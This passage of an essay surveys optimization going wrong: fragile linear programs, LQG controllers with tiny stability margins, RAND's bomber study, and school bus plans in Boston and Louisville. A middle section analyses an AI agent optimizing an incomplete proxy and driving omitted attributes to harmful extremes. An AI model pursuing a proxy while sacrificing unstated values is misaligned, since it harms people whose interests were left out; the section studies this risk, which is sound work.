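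Their design for a truss, a frame of thin bars, failed because the formal problem included only one load, not because of cancellation. The solver distributed all of a fixed weight of material to make the frame as stiff as possible against that load. Under a stray load only 1% as large, the compliance, which measures how much the frame yields, was 17 times its value under the stated load. This is closer to a structural error than to a wrong number.

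The advantage of such extreme solutions can be tiny. For every NETLIB problem in the study, a solution that withstands errors of 0.1% has an objective value less than 1% worse than the optimum.

### Optimal control before 1975

Control engineers had a similar experience with systems that need constant correction. An autopilot reads its sensors, moves the control surfaces and reads the sensors again. Around 1960, theorists worked out how to derive the whole rule for doing this from one formal problem, known as linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. The system's state x is a list of quantities such as speed and pitch, u is the control input and y is what the sensors measure. The model is

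- dx/dt = Ax + Bu + process noise
- y = Cx + measurement noise

where A, B and C are known matrices. "Linear" refers to these equations and "Gaussian" to the noise, which is normally distributed. The objective is quadratic: the controller should minimize the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the matrices Q and R set the relative cost of deviations and control effort.

The optimal controller has two parts. A Kalman filter runs the model alongside the real system and uses each measurement to correct x̂, its estimate of the state. A regulator then sets u = −Kx̂, where K is the matrix that would be optimal if the state were known exactly. A regulator that works from the exact state is called a linear-quadratic (LQ) regulator.

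Safonov and Fan (1997) write in *Editorial*, their introduction to a journal issue on stability margins, that this branch of control theory was in "a state of crisis" by 1975. They give two examples. In a classified study, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine caused the vessel to surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader, a fighter aircraft that NASA used to test digital controls, ended with an acknowledgement of "certain theoretical weaknesses" and a recommendation for common-sense changes to designs based on pure theory. Safonov and Fan attribute both disappointments to a neglect of stability margins, meaning how far the real system can differ from the model before deviations grow instead of dying out.

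Michael Athans was a consultant on the submarine and led the aircraft study. His own account in *The Remarkable Story of NASA Grant NGL-22-009-124* (Athans, 1984) differs somewhat. He dates the submarine work to 1973 and calls the design LQ-based. Large disturbances pushed one control surface to its limit, and the submarine oscillated while the surface stayed there. A surface at its limit moves less than the controller commands, which is equivalent to a weaker actuator. Athans realized that nobody knew how much weakening such designs could tolerate when they had several inputs and outputs, and his group at MIT began studying the question.

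The F-8C is weaker evidence against LQG control. *The Stochastic Control of the F-8C Aircraft*, a 1975 conference paper by Athans, Greene and colleagues, describes a bank of LQG controllers, each designed for a different combination of speed and altitude. A computer estimated which controller's model best fitted the sensor readings and blended the controllers' commands accordingly. Athans and colleagues warned that using the controller for one flight condition in another could make the aircraft unstable, but they judged the overall performance in simulation "very good". In 1984 Athans recalled that the blending algorithm did "several strange things that we could not explain", so the strange behaviour may have come from the blending rather than from the LQG controllers themselves. Of the parallel projects NASA funded, only Honeywell's, which NASA's grant monitor had considered the most conservative,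 was eventually flight-tested successfully.

### Doyle's counterexample

In 1978 John Doyle showed that an LQG controller can have an arbitrarily small stability margin. Doyle was a former MIT student who had left, Athans joked, "to get away from all this LQG stuff". His example has two states, one input and one sensor:

- dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
- dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w
- y = x₁ + v.

Without control, any deviation grows exponentially. The process noise w has intensity σ and the measurement noise v has intensity 1. The optimal controller minimizes the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q leads to tighter control.

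The optimal input is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter adds d(y − x̂₁) to the rate of change of each estimate, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Now let the actuator deliver m times the commanded input, while the filter still assumes m = 1. The system's natural motions have the form e^(st), where s is a root of a polynomial. Writing p for s − 1, the polynomial is

p⁴ + (d + f)p³ + (df + d + f)p² + m·df(2p + 1).

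The system is stable if every root has a negative real part, and for this all the coefficients must be positive when the polynomial is written in powers of s. The constant term is 1 + df − m·df, which is positive only if

m < 1 + 1/(df).

The coefficient of s is d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df, so m must also be greater than 1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df). This lower limit is necessary but not sufficient. The full Routh–Hurwitz test adds inequalities that combine the coefficients, and these give a stricter lower limit.

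At q = σ = 1, f and d are both about 4.24 and df is 17.9, so the system becomes unstable if the actuator is only 5.6% stronger than the model assumes. The simple condition would allow the actuator to be 12.5% weaker than assumed, but the full test allows only 7.9%. The table gives the exact limits for several values of q and σ.

| q and σ | df | Largest tolerable increase in m | Largest tolerable decrease in m |
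|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 16 | 6.25% | 7.6% |
| 1 | 17.9 | 5.6% | 7.9% |
| 60 | 100 | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 10,408 | 0.01% | 0.95% |

The constant term resembles constraint 372. At q = σ = 60 it is 101 − 100m, which equals 1 when m = 1. Because two large numbers nearly cancel, a 1% error in the second can reduce the difference to zero. Raising q or σ makes both numbers larger. Engineers at the time often made such changes, hoping to make a system less sensitive to disturbances and modelling errors.

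### Where the fragility comes from

If sensors measured both states exactly, the controller would need no filter and could set u = −f(x₁ + x₂). The polynomial would then be s² + (mf − 2)s + 1, and the system would be stable for every m above 2/f. Since f is always more than 4, the system would be stable with the actuator at half strength or anything above it. Raising q would widen the margin instead of shrinking it.

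The LQ regulator has this tolerance in general. Safonov and Fan credit P. K. Wong with proving in 1975 that it can withstand a 50% reduction or any increase in the gain (the factor m in Doyle's example) of every input channel at once. A year later Safonov and Athans showed that it also withstands phase shifts of up to 60 degrees, which move a signal earlier or later by up to a sixth of a cycle.

For a system with one input, both limits follow from the return-difference inequality. Let L(ω) be a complex number that describes how a wave of frequency ω changes in size and phase on one trip around the control loop. An originally stable loop reaches the edge of instability when some L(ω) equals −1, because the wave then sustains itself. By the return-difference inequality, L(ω) is always at least 1 away from −1 for an LQ regulator. If the actuator's strength changes by a factor m, the dangerous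 value of L becomes −1/m. For every m above one half, −1/m lies between −2 and 0, which is less than 1 away from −1, so L can't equal it. The phase limit is 60 degrees because a point that is 1 away from both 0 and −1 forms an equilateral triangle with them.

*Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) uses this guarantee in a controller for wing rock, an unwanted rolling oscillation in aircraft. The guarantee holds at every flight condition for which engineers design such a controller. The design includes an observer, an algorithm that estimates disturbances from measurements. It leaves the guaranteed margins at the inputs unchanged but limits the tolerable increase in the yaw-rate sensor's gain to 32 decibels, a factor of about 40.

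The LQ guarantee doesn't cover a control surface that stops far short of its commanded angle. If the controller commands 30 degrees and the surface stops at 10, the effective gain falls to one third of its design value, and the guarantee only covers reductions to one half. The submarine in Athans's account may have had this problem. The guarantee also assumes that the controller acts continuously. Controllers that act at intervals, like those in the F-8C study, which updated eight times a second, have smaller margins that depend on the system.

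With a filter, the margins depend heavily on what the designer assumes about noise. In Doyle's example, the same disturbance affects both states equally, and no choice of σ can raise the tolerable increase in m above 6.25%. If the designer instead assumes that the disturbance enters only the second state, as the control input does, the range of tolerable m is still narrow at q = σ = 1, from 0.91 to 1.08. Raising σ to a million widens the range to between 0.52 and 6.05. At a trillion, it is between 0.47 and 167, almost as wide as with both states measured.

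Assuming a large disturbance at the input makes the filter rely less on the model's prediction and more on the sensor. Athans credits Gunter Stein of Honeywell as the main force behind a design method based on this idea, LQG with loop transfer recovery. Designers who use it deliberately give up the filter's optimality. If the real disturbance is small, a filter designed for σ = 1,000,000 corrects its estimates far too strongly. The two correction factors rise from about 4 and 5 at σ = 1 to about 47 and 1,046, so the filter passes much more sensor noise to the actuator.

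A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the most common type in industry, is simpler and can also stabilize Doyle's system with the same single sensor. It responds to an error, the error's accumulated total and its rate of change. With settings from a simple tuning rule, it keeps the system stable for every m above one third. The narrow limits that Doyle found are therefore not inherent in the system or its sensor. However, the PID controller tolerates less delay, about 0.08 seconds compared with 0.13 for the LQG controller at q = σ = 1, if the model measures time in seconds.

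Delay is also the weakness of the LQ regulator when q is large. These are the margins for Doyle's system with both states measured:

| q | Smallest tolerable m | Phase margin | Tolerable delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 62° | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.059 | 87° | 0.045 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 90° | 0.0016 |

The regulator with the largest q is the most robust as measured by gain and phase margins, but it reacts so quickly that a delay of less than two milliseconds eliminates its phase margin. A delay of τ shifts the phase by ωτ at frequency ω, and the relevant frequency rises almost in proportion to f. Every real sensor and computer adds some delay, which this model omits. Tightening the control therefore makes the system less sensitive to a parameter error (the wrong actuator strength) but more sensitive to a structural error (the missing delay).

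Some systems are fragile under any controller. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) point to ill-conditioned systems and to some whose sensors provide awkward information about an unstable motion. They also study controllers learned from data when the model is unknown, and prove a lower bound on the average extra cost compared with the optimal controller. The bound holds for any learning method over a small neighbourhood of possible systems. It depends on how sensitive the cost is to errors in the model's parameters and on how precisely the data determine those parameters. Variants of Doyle's example can therefore require a great deal of data. The results also suggest that, with enough data, estimating a model and treating it as exact is about as good as any other method. This approach is reasonable once the errors are small enough for the system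 at hand, but for a fragile system that may take far more data than engineers have.

### From optimality to robustness

Rosenbrock and McMorran had already objected in 1971 that LQG theory ignored the essential requirement that a system keep an adequate margin when its loop gains change in any combination. But as Safonov and Fan recall, academic theorists had been developing methods since 1959 that guaranteed optimal control if the model was accurate enough. By 1975, most doctoral students in control no longer learned the older methods, which centered on stability margins.

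In 1976 Safonov and Athans began using the word "robustness" for stability margins in systems with many inputs, and by 1979 the subject had its own international workshop. In 1980 studies at MIT found that the standard adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves as they run, had vanishingly small margins too. Athans explains that their stability proofs relied on assumptions that real systems always violate, because every real system has fast dynamics that the model omits. In 1981 George Zames introduced H∞ control, which minimizes the largest amplification of a disturbance at any frequency, whereas LQG minimizes an average. This made it easier to include model errors directly in the formal problem.

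Engineers still combine the two approaches. LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves, has more than 300 controllers at each of its two sites to hold its mirrors and other parts steady, and noise from these controllers limits what it can detect at low frequencies. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) explain that the optimal controllers lie at the edge of stability, where a small change in the instrument or even a rounding error can make them unstable. One reason is that the noise varies by 8 to 12 orders of magnitude across frequencies. They therefore combine the LQG objective with an H∞ requirement that keeps the controller away from the edge, and apply the method to one of the loops that align the mirrors. The pure LQG solution still provides a lower bound on the noise, which is useful because LIGO's engineers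 tune most controllers by hand and would otherwise have to judge from experience when to stop.

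## Goals and limits that were never written down

Even when every number in a formal problem is exact, the optimum may be one that nobody wants, as with the bouillon cubes in Dantzig's diet. The computer scientist Stuart Russell writes more generally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some of its variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable.

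Nothing in the optimization pushes a variable to an extreme if the variable affects neither the objective nor any constraint. The danger arises when the variable uses a scarce resource that could serve the objective instead. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this competition for resources mathematically and proves when it must lead to a bad outcome.

### Attributes that share a resource

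In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers called attributes, each measuring something a person cares about. The true goal V is continuous and increases with every attribute. A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and increases with every attribute. Once C(s) reaches 0, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

The person can't list every attribute that matters, so they give an AI agent a proxy f that depends on only some of them and increases with each of those. The agent changes the world gradually, through feasible states, and f eventually approaches its highest feasible value or grows without limit. These are the only assumptions about the route, so the results hold for any optimization method that eventually succeeds.

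If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could increase f by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome need not be bad, since the minimum may be acceptable.

Their main theorem is about how bad the outcome can get. Pick any level of value u, however low. Pursuing any incomplete proxy will eventually bring V below u if two conditions hold:

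- For every level of value, the feasible states worth at least that much form a compact set. Here this means that no attribute can go to plus or minus infinity while the state stays feasible and worth that much.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. How low depends on u and on the proxy.

The proof starts with the feasible states worth at least u. Compactness guarantees that one of them, s*, has the highest f. From s*, the agent can lower an omitted attribute slightly, if the floor allows it, and raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state is feasible and has a higher f than s*, so it must be worth less than u. Therefore no state worth u or more reaches the highest f overall, and once an agent gets close enough to that maximum, its state is worth less than u.

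Compactness is also necessary, in a limited sense. If it fails for some u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete proxy that the agent can raise to its limit while V keeps returning to u or higher. Other incomplete proxies may still do harm.

In a small example, two attributes, a and b, share ten units of a resource, so a + b ≤ 10. The true goal is V = ln a + ln b, but the proxy is just f = a. At the start, a and b are both 2 and six units are idle, and the agent uses those first. The table shows how V changes from there, with a different true goal, √a + √b, for comparison.

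| a | b | ln a + ln b | √a + √b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 | 2.83 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 3.46 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 | 3.19 |
| 10 | 0 | no lower limit | 3.16 |

With logarithms, spending the idle units doubles V from 1.39 to 2.77, which is not far below the best possible value of 3.22 at (5, 5). But f can still rise from 8 to 10, so the agent starts taking units from b. That last 25% on the proxy costs everything that the first six units gained and then lowers V without limit. The step in the proof is easy to see at (9, 1), which has the highest a of all states worth at least 2.20. Moving another tenth of a unit from b to a raises the proxy to 9.1 and lowers V to 2.10. (To fit the example to the theorem exactly, treat ln a and ln b as the attributes, since they can fall to minus infinity.)

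With square roots, the same search ends at (10, 0), where V is 3.16. People would have been better off if the agent had stopped at (8, 2), but they are still better off than at the start. Although both versions of V have diminishing returns, with logarithms having no b is infinitely bad, and no amount of a can make up for it. Having no b is bearable with square roots, so the floor at b = 0 is too high for the theorem's second condition to hold for any u below 3.16.

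The harm an omission can do therefore depends on what the formal problem leaves out. A logarithm is a reasonable model of the value of food or sleep, which nobody can do without, and a square root is closer to the value of variety in a menu. A designer can't use the theorem to find out which kind of thing they have forgotten.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that ranks posts for a website's users. V is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being extremely hard. The initial ranking has plenty of diversity and well-being. As the system optimizes the proxy, V rises at first, then levels off and falls. V ends below its starting value whichever two attributes the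 proxy contains.

The paper says that this example meets the conditions of its theorem, but it doesn't. C does not increase with every attribute, because a negative attribute has a positive square. Pushing diversity below zero would therefore use up resources instead of freeing them, so the loss is bounded. If the proxy is the sum of the attributes it contains, V ends at 10 with one attribute, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four.

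### When an omission does little harm

The theorem describes the end of the search, and an omission may do no harm before then. While some resources are unused, the agent can increase a without reducing b. A high enough floor on b also limits the damage. If a law guaranteed half a unit of b in the logarithmic example, the agent would end at (9.5, 0.5) with V at 1.56, still above its starting value. Any floor above about 0.42 would keep V above that value.

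Omissions are also harmless when the attributes don't compete, a case the model excludes by assumption. Maximizing the proxy can even preserve the omitted attribute. If producing a requires b, so that a can't exceed 5b, maximizing a keeps b at 1.67, and V ends at 2.63. A solver will account for this dependence only if somebody has written it into the formal problem.

If V is a + b, the two attributes are perfect substitutes, so trading a unit of one for a unit of the other leaves V unchanged. Majka and El-Mhamdi's 2025 formula for selection by a noisy estimate extends this to uneven trades. Suppose a and b are normally distributed across the available options, and the chooser selects for high a. Each extra unit of a raises the expected V by half a unit if it comes with half a unit less of b on average, and lowers it by one unit if it comes with two units less. In this linear case, ignoring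 b does harm only if each extra unit of a comes with a loss of more than one unit of b on average.

The risk of extreme settings also depends on the kind of objective. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell's remark, accepts that they are likely when a system maximizes something and so reaches values that would not occur naturally, but questions whether they are likely when variables only need to take plausible values. In the ten-unit example, an agent with the goal a = 8 could use the idle units and would have no reason to touch b. But as the title suggests, keeping a quantity steady can also be demanding. If a fluctuated at random and the agent had to hold it as close to 8 as possible, every unit of b would be useful as a reserve.

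Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that an incomplete proxy is safe if the agent must leave the omitted attributes unchanged. The proxy can then be V with those attributes held at their current values, so any gain in f is an equal gain in V. In the example, b stays at 2 and the agent stops at (8, 2). In practice, somebody has to tell the agent which attributes to leave alone, which is hard when the proxy was incomplete because nobody could list everything that mattered.

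Another approach is to change the proxy as the world changes. An attribute's sensitivity is the gain in V per unit of resource spent on it. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and the agent wastes nothing, then small enough improvements in f also improve V. At (8, 2), the sensitivity is 1/8 for a and 1/2 for b, so the person should make b the proxy and stop the agent at (5, 5). This works only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to notice and respond. The agent must also waste nothing, because an agent that might destroy a great deal of b for a tiny gain in a is safe only if somebody switches it off immediately.

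### Boston's school start times

In Boston, people protested against an optimized plan for school start times before it took effect. Boston Public Schools held a competition for a better way to route its buses and realign its start times. According to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won both phases and built the model. The district proposed new hours for the 2018–2019 school year but withdrew them on 22 December 2017 after weeks of protest.

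The superintendent, Tommy Chang, explained the decision in a letter, printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*. He wrote that the new policy was meant to give high schools later starts, release elementary schools earlier, prioritize medically fragile students, and end inequities in the existing hours. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* lists efficiency as another aim of the competition. These stated aims did not include keeping the hours around which families had already organized their lives. Chang wrote that the changes had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended.

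School start times trade off against one another, much as attributes do in the model. If the same bus serves several schools in turn, they can't all start at once, so moving the high schools later puts pressure on the others to start earlier. QUEST, a Boston parents' group, collected press reports of a meeting at which hundreds of parents objected to earlier starts for elementary schools. A parent named Erin Birmingham told the School Committee, "Your algorithm does not value our kids." Some parents said they might have to leave the city.

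Parents had arranged jobs and childcare around the existing school hours, so part of the harm a new start time would do to families depended on the old one. An objective that scores each schedule without reference to the current one can't include this harm, even if it measures sleep and learning perfectly. It needs a term for how far the new schedule departs from the current one.

Adding such a term would not have settled the dispute, because Boston didn't have a single V. In a statement quoted by the Dorchester Reporter, the teachers' union welcomed the withdrawal but called it difficult news for schools that start at 9:30 and finish after 4:10, and for the many families who had looked forward to later high school starts. Chang presented the policy as correcting inequities, while a statement on QUEST's website called the decision "not racially equitable". The model of omitted attributes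 starts from one person's true goal, so it can't determine how much weight each family should get.

On the day of the withdrawal, the Boston Globe published an opinion piece defending the modellers. QUEST's *Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked* (2017) linked to it and asked why people were blaming algorithms for political decisions, and whether the city was sacrificing families' needs to save money. The defence is right that the solver did what officials asked, but it also requires officials to have foreseen objections that many parents raised only when they saw a concrete timetable.

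The district kept the team's routing algorithm, which assigns students to stops, combines stops into routes and assigns buses to the routes. The algorithm reduced the bus fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017, and the district used it for a second year. Improving the routes without changing school hours leaves most of a family's day as it was. This is close to the safe case in the theory, in which the agent must leave the omitted attributes unchanged.

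### RAND's bomber study

In the late 1940s the US Air Force asked RAND, a new research organization that advised it, which aircraft and atomic bombs to buy. *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (Watts, 2017) describes the resulting study, which Edwin Paxson's team finished in March 1950. Paxson had hoped to develop a mathematical science of warfare. Under pressure to deliver, he settled on the narrower problem of finding the bombs and aircraft that would do the most damage in an initial strike on the Soviet Union, given a fixed amount of fissile material and a fixed four-year budget.

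The team considered at least 400,000 combinations and used three criteria:

- damage inflicted for a fixed cost, regardless of losses
- damage inflicted per pound of aircraft lost
- damage inflicted per aircrew lost.

The study therefore counted lost crews in only one of its three criteria. That criterion favoured a bomber of about 170,000 pounds, because a larger aircraft can do more damage for each crew it puts at risk. The other two favoured a bomber of about 107,000 pounds. Under all three criteria, the study recommended turboprops, which use a turbine to drive propellers and were cheaper than jets. The Air Force had already ordered its first jet bombers and rejected the advice.

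The study gave no value to anything after the first strike. Staff at the Air University, the Air Force's centre for professional education, pointed out that surviving bombers could fly again and that a study of several strikes would probably favour jets. Paxson's team also did not consider a limited strike to make Moscow halt an invasion of Europe, or an attack on Soviet nuclear forces instead of industry. They assumed the United States would have no hydrogen bombs before 1960, though the first entered service in 1955.

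Watts quotes the historian Andrew May, who said the recommended aircraft "could perform just well enough to bomb the Soviet Union's key industries". The theory of omitted attributes predicts this. Extra performance costs money, and if it adds nothing to the damage from a single strike, an optimizer cuts performance to the minimum the strike requires and spends the savings on more bombers.

The study also made errors in the factors it did include. Paxson and a colleague used game theory to model duels between bombers and fighters, and calculated that a fighter in a certain position would shoot down the bomber 60% of the time, when the actual rate in the Second World War had been 2%.

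Watts thinks the Air Force was right, and cites the B-52, a jet bomber that entered service in 1955 and that the Air Force expects to fly until at least 2040. However, the case against the study relies partly on hindsight. President Truman's budget for the year to June 1950 limited defence spending to $14.3 billion, and some senior officers sympathized with advice that took this limit seriously. Three months after Paxson's team finished, North Korea invaded the South, and the next year's defence budget exceeded $47 billion. The Air University staff thought jets would be more efficient if there were more money, so the low budget may explain much of the study's recommendation. Using the wrong budget was a parameter error that few people could have avoided, but the team could have corrected its structural error, the omission of second missions, in 1950.

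### The criterion problem

RAND's economists, under Charles Hitch, saw a general difficulty in studies like Paxson's, which was how to choose the measure for comparing options. They called it the criterion problem. In *What Is the Best System?*, a January 1951 paper that Watts quotes at length, six of them argued that maximizing the ratio of one physical output to one physical input will normally select an inefficient system. Repeatedly doubling a single input rarely keeps doubling the output, and other inputs are scarce too, so getting the most output per unit of one input wastes the rest. The inputs left out of the ratio are in the same position as b in the ten-unit example. For instance, damage per pound of aircraft lost gives no weight to crews.

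Ratios also leave out scale. Roland McKean, another RAND economist, later compared a bombing system that destroys 10 targets for $1 billion with one that destroys 200 targets for $50 billion. The first destroys 10 targets per billion dollars and the second only 4, but the first might "merely invite and lose a war inexpensively". This objection applies to Paxson's second and third criteria, because a force can do well per pound or per crew lost by risking little and destroying little. It doesn't apply to his first criterion, because when the cost is fixed, the highest ratio also means the most damage.

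In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Hitch (1953) complained that researchers had neglected the problem of choosing a payoff function and apparently usually dealt with it by "assuming the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind". If several came to mind, he said, they tried them all and compromised among the results. In *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, a reply to Koopman's address, Hitch agreed that the most common fallacies in operations research lie in the choice of criteria.

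Hitch and McKean (1960), in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, define the best system as the one with the greatest excess of gains over costs. But in military problems there is no generally accepted way to subtract dollars or lost aircraft from targets destroyed. The common errors they list include ignoring the absolute size of a gain or cost and neglecting spillovers, which are effects on activities outside the analysis. Watts thinks the turboprop recommendation neglected a spillover, because buying turboprops would have kept the Air Force from embracing jet technology.

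Even careful planners can end up with incomplete criteria. McKean (1957) explains in *Criteria of efficiency in government expenditures* that governments have to break large problems into manageable parts, and then risk applying inconsistent criteria to them. An office that chooses bombers can't also settle national strategy, so it needs some stand-in for what the nation wants from its bombers. Hitch and McKean considered it completely impractical to define and maximize a single measure of national welfare for security decisions.

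Analysts do sometimes find the missing attribute. In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND where to build overseas bases for its bombers. Bases close to the Soviet Union looked best when judged only by the distance to the bombers' targets. Albert Wohlstetter realized that such bases would become increasingly easy to attack, and his team added the distance from which an enemy could strike them to the analysis. They recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases only for refuelling. According to a RAND colleague whom Watts cites, the study made the bomber force more secure and saved a billion dollars in planned construction. Wohlstetter's team gave the Air Force about 92 briefings during the study, and officers commented on the results as it developed.

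The wartime analysts who came before RAND had faster feedback. They advised on questions such as how large convoys should be and whether to paint night bombers black or white, and combat soon showed whether the advice worked. If the Air Force had accepted Paxson's recommendation, it would have had to live with the result for 10 to 15 years or more.

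## Schedules with the spare time removed

Spare minutes in a timetable, like spare performance in Paxson's bombers, have no value in a formal problem that leaves out their purpose. Scheduling models usually give each trip a fixed duration. If a bus run takes 45 minutes in the model, it takes 45 minutes every day, so slack between runs only makes the schedule less efficient.

Suppose a school district has to cover 600 runs in a three-hour morning, and each run takes 45 minutes including the drive to its first stop. With 15 spare minutes per run, a bus can make three runs, so the district needs 200 buses. With no spare minutes, a bus can make four, so the district needs only 150. A solver that minimizes the number of buses will choose the second plan, because the formal problem includes no penalty for removing the spare time.

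### How a delay passes to the next run

Now suppose each run has a one-in-four chance of taking 20 minutes longer than planned, independently of the others. The average delay is then 5 minutes. Let Xᵢ be the delay on run i, s the spare minutes in the timetable for each run, and Lᵢ how late the bus reaches school i. Then

Lᵢ = max(0, Lᵢ₋₁ + Xᵢ − s), with L₀ = 0.

The maximum is there because a bus that is ahead of time has to wait. It can't start the next run early, when the children are not yet at their stops. For a bus with three linked runs, the formula gives these results:

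| Spare minutes per run | Average lateness at first school | At second school | At third school | Chance of being late at third school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 58% |
| 5 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 8.7 | 58% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 30% |
| 15 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 25% |

With no slack, every delay carries over into all of the bus's later runs. In the four-run plan, the bus would reach the fourth school late 68% of the time and would arrive 20 minutes late on average.

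The second row shows why accurate averages don't solve the problem. A planner who adds the average delay to each run allows 50 minutes instead of 45, and the model then predicts that the bus will be on time at every school, but it is late at the third school more than half the time. The bus waits when it is early, so only delays carry over to the next run. Real delays are also rarely independent. Snow slows all three runs, which makes very late arrivals more common than in this example.

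### Louisville's inputs

Jefferson County Public Schools, which serves Louisville, Kentucky, had too few bus drivers, and in 2021 it hired the company AlphaRoute to redesign its school start times and bus routes. Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner (2023), in *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids*, report that Dimitris Bertsimas, who had led the work on Boston's start times, co-founded the company. The new plan took effect on August 9, 2023, and failed so badly that the district closed its schools. The district then commissioned an audit from the consulting firm Prismatic Services, published as *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*.

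AlphaRoute asked the district to fill in a spreadsheet of objectives and limits, and later added its own notes. The audit treats these notes as changes to the planning inputs. The table compares some of the notes with the district's first answers.

| Input | District's answer | AlphaRoute's note |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each pupil getting on or off | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
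| Arrival before the opening bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Arrival before the dismissal bell | ideally 15–20 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Wait at a school before the next run | probably 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Longest ride | formerly 60 minutes, since extended | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |
| High-school pupils per bus | 66, ideally fewer | 55 |

For a run with 10 stops and 40 pupils, boarding would take 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, by the district's figures and half that by AlphaRoute's. If the district's figures were right, the bus would fall more than eight minutes behind on each run. The schedule leaves only five minutes before the bell, so the bus would be late for its first school even in perfect traffic. But the district's figures may have been wrong. Prismatic Services takes the question marks as a sign that the person answering did not know what the district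 actually used, and the audit gives no measured boarding times.

The objective changed too. The district wanted greater efficiency "in order to improve student experience", and listed later starts for older pupils, less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute's note began with "reduce bus count", followed by instructions about start times. The notes also lowered the maximum load for older pupils and limited ride length, so the auditors' complaint that crowding and ride length were ignored is not quite fair. But limiting ride length is different from aiming for shorter rides, because a solver can still lengthen a ride to the 70 minutes allowed if that saves a bus.

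The district also allowed buses to reach a school up to 40 minutes before the opening bell or after dismissal. Some staff thought they had told AlphaRoute that this was only for exceptional cases, but the company treated it as generally acceptable in its drafts. The district had allowed 55 minutes the year before, so the new limit would have been an improvement if few buses had used it, but the plan used it widely.

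Although the plan had hardly any spare time, one error left it with thousands of spare seats. The district apparently gave AlphaRoute a list of every pupil entitled to a bus rather than an estimate of who would ride. About 62,700 pupils were eligible, but drivers counted only 51,109 on their morning runs in December 2023.

### The first day of school

In early July, AlphaRoute told the district that it had a plan with 567 buses. The district had finished the previous school year with 731 routes. Most drivers had been making two runs each morning and two each afternoon. In January 2024, 69% of buses made at least three runs in the morning, and 57% made at least four in the afternoon. Most routes also differed between morning and afternoon, because AlphaRoute expected this to save about 10% of the buses. The objective counted buses rather than miles, and the recorded mileage for December 2023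 was 45% higher than a year earlier. The auditors suspect that the separate afternoon routes and less use of depots where pupils changed buses contributed to the increase.

District staff had expected to receive most routes in March and the special education routes in May. According to the audit, they received a first version on July 10 and the final one on July 17, 23 days before school opened. Transportation staff and principals found pupils without stops, runs that were too long and buses with no afternoon schedule. Some buses were scheduled to arrive late. Several days before opening, district leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. One principal's team pointed out that buses would arrive more than an hour after dismissal, and the central office essentially told the team to wait and see what happened on the first day.

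On August 9, some children waited for buses that never came, and others got home at nearly 10 p.m. The district closed its schools for more than a week and began reopening them in stages on August 18. In the auditors' GPS data, 68% of morning bus arrivals were after the opening bell. The share was 45% at schools starting at 7:40, 74% at those starting at 8:40 and more than 80% at those starting at 9:40.

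The example of three linked runs predicts this kind of increase, though the GPS figures may include some false late arrivals because the district had not set up the tracking software properly. In a survey four months later, 56% of principals whose schools started by 8:10 told the auditors that their last morning bus usually arrived by the bell, compared with 3% of those with start times from 8:40 to 9:30 and none with later starts. When the auditors visited schools in January, they found late buses at all three main start times, without a clear trend, but they observed only four schools at each.

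### What caused the failure

The district's superintendent, Marty Pollio, and AlphaRoute both pointed to about 5,000 stops that district staff had added to the July plan, an increase of 15%. Staff had not allowed enough time for the new stops or adjusted the runs that followed. Loller and colleagues quote Pollio as saying, "We had some room for error in our former schedule," but the new one had none. He said many of the added stops were for newly enrolled pupils and for parents who had asked for a different location.

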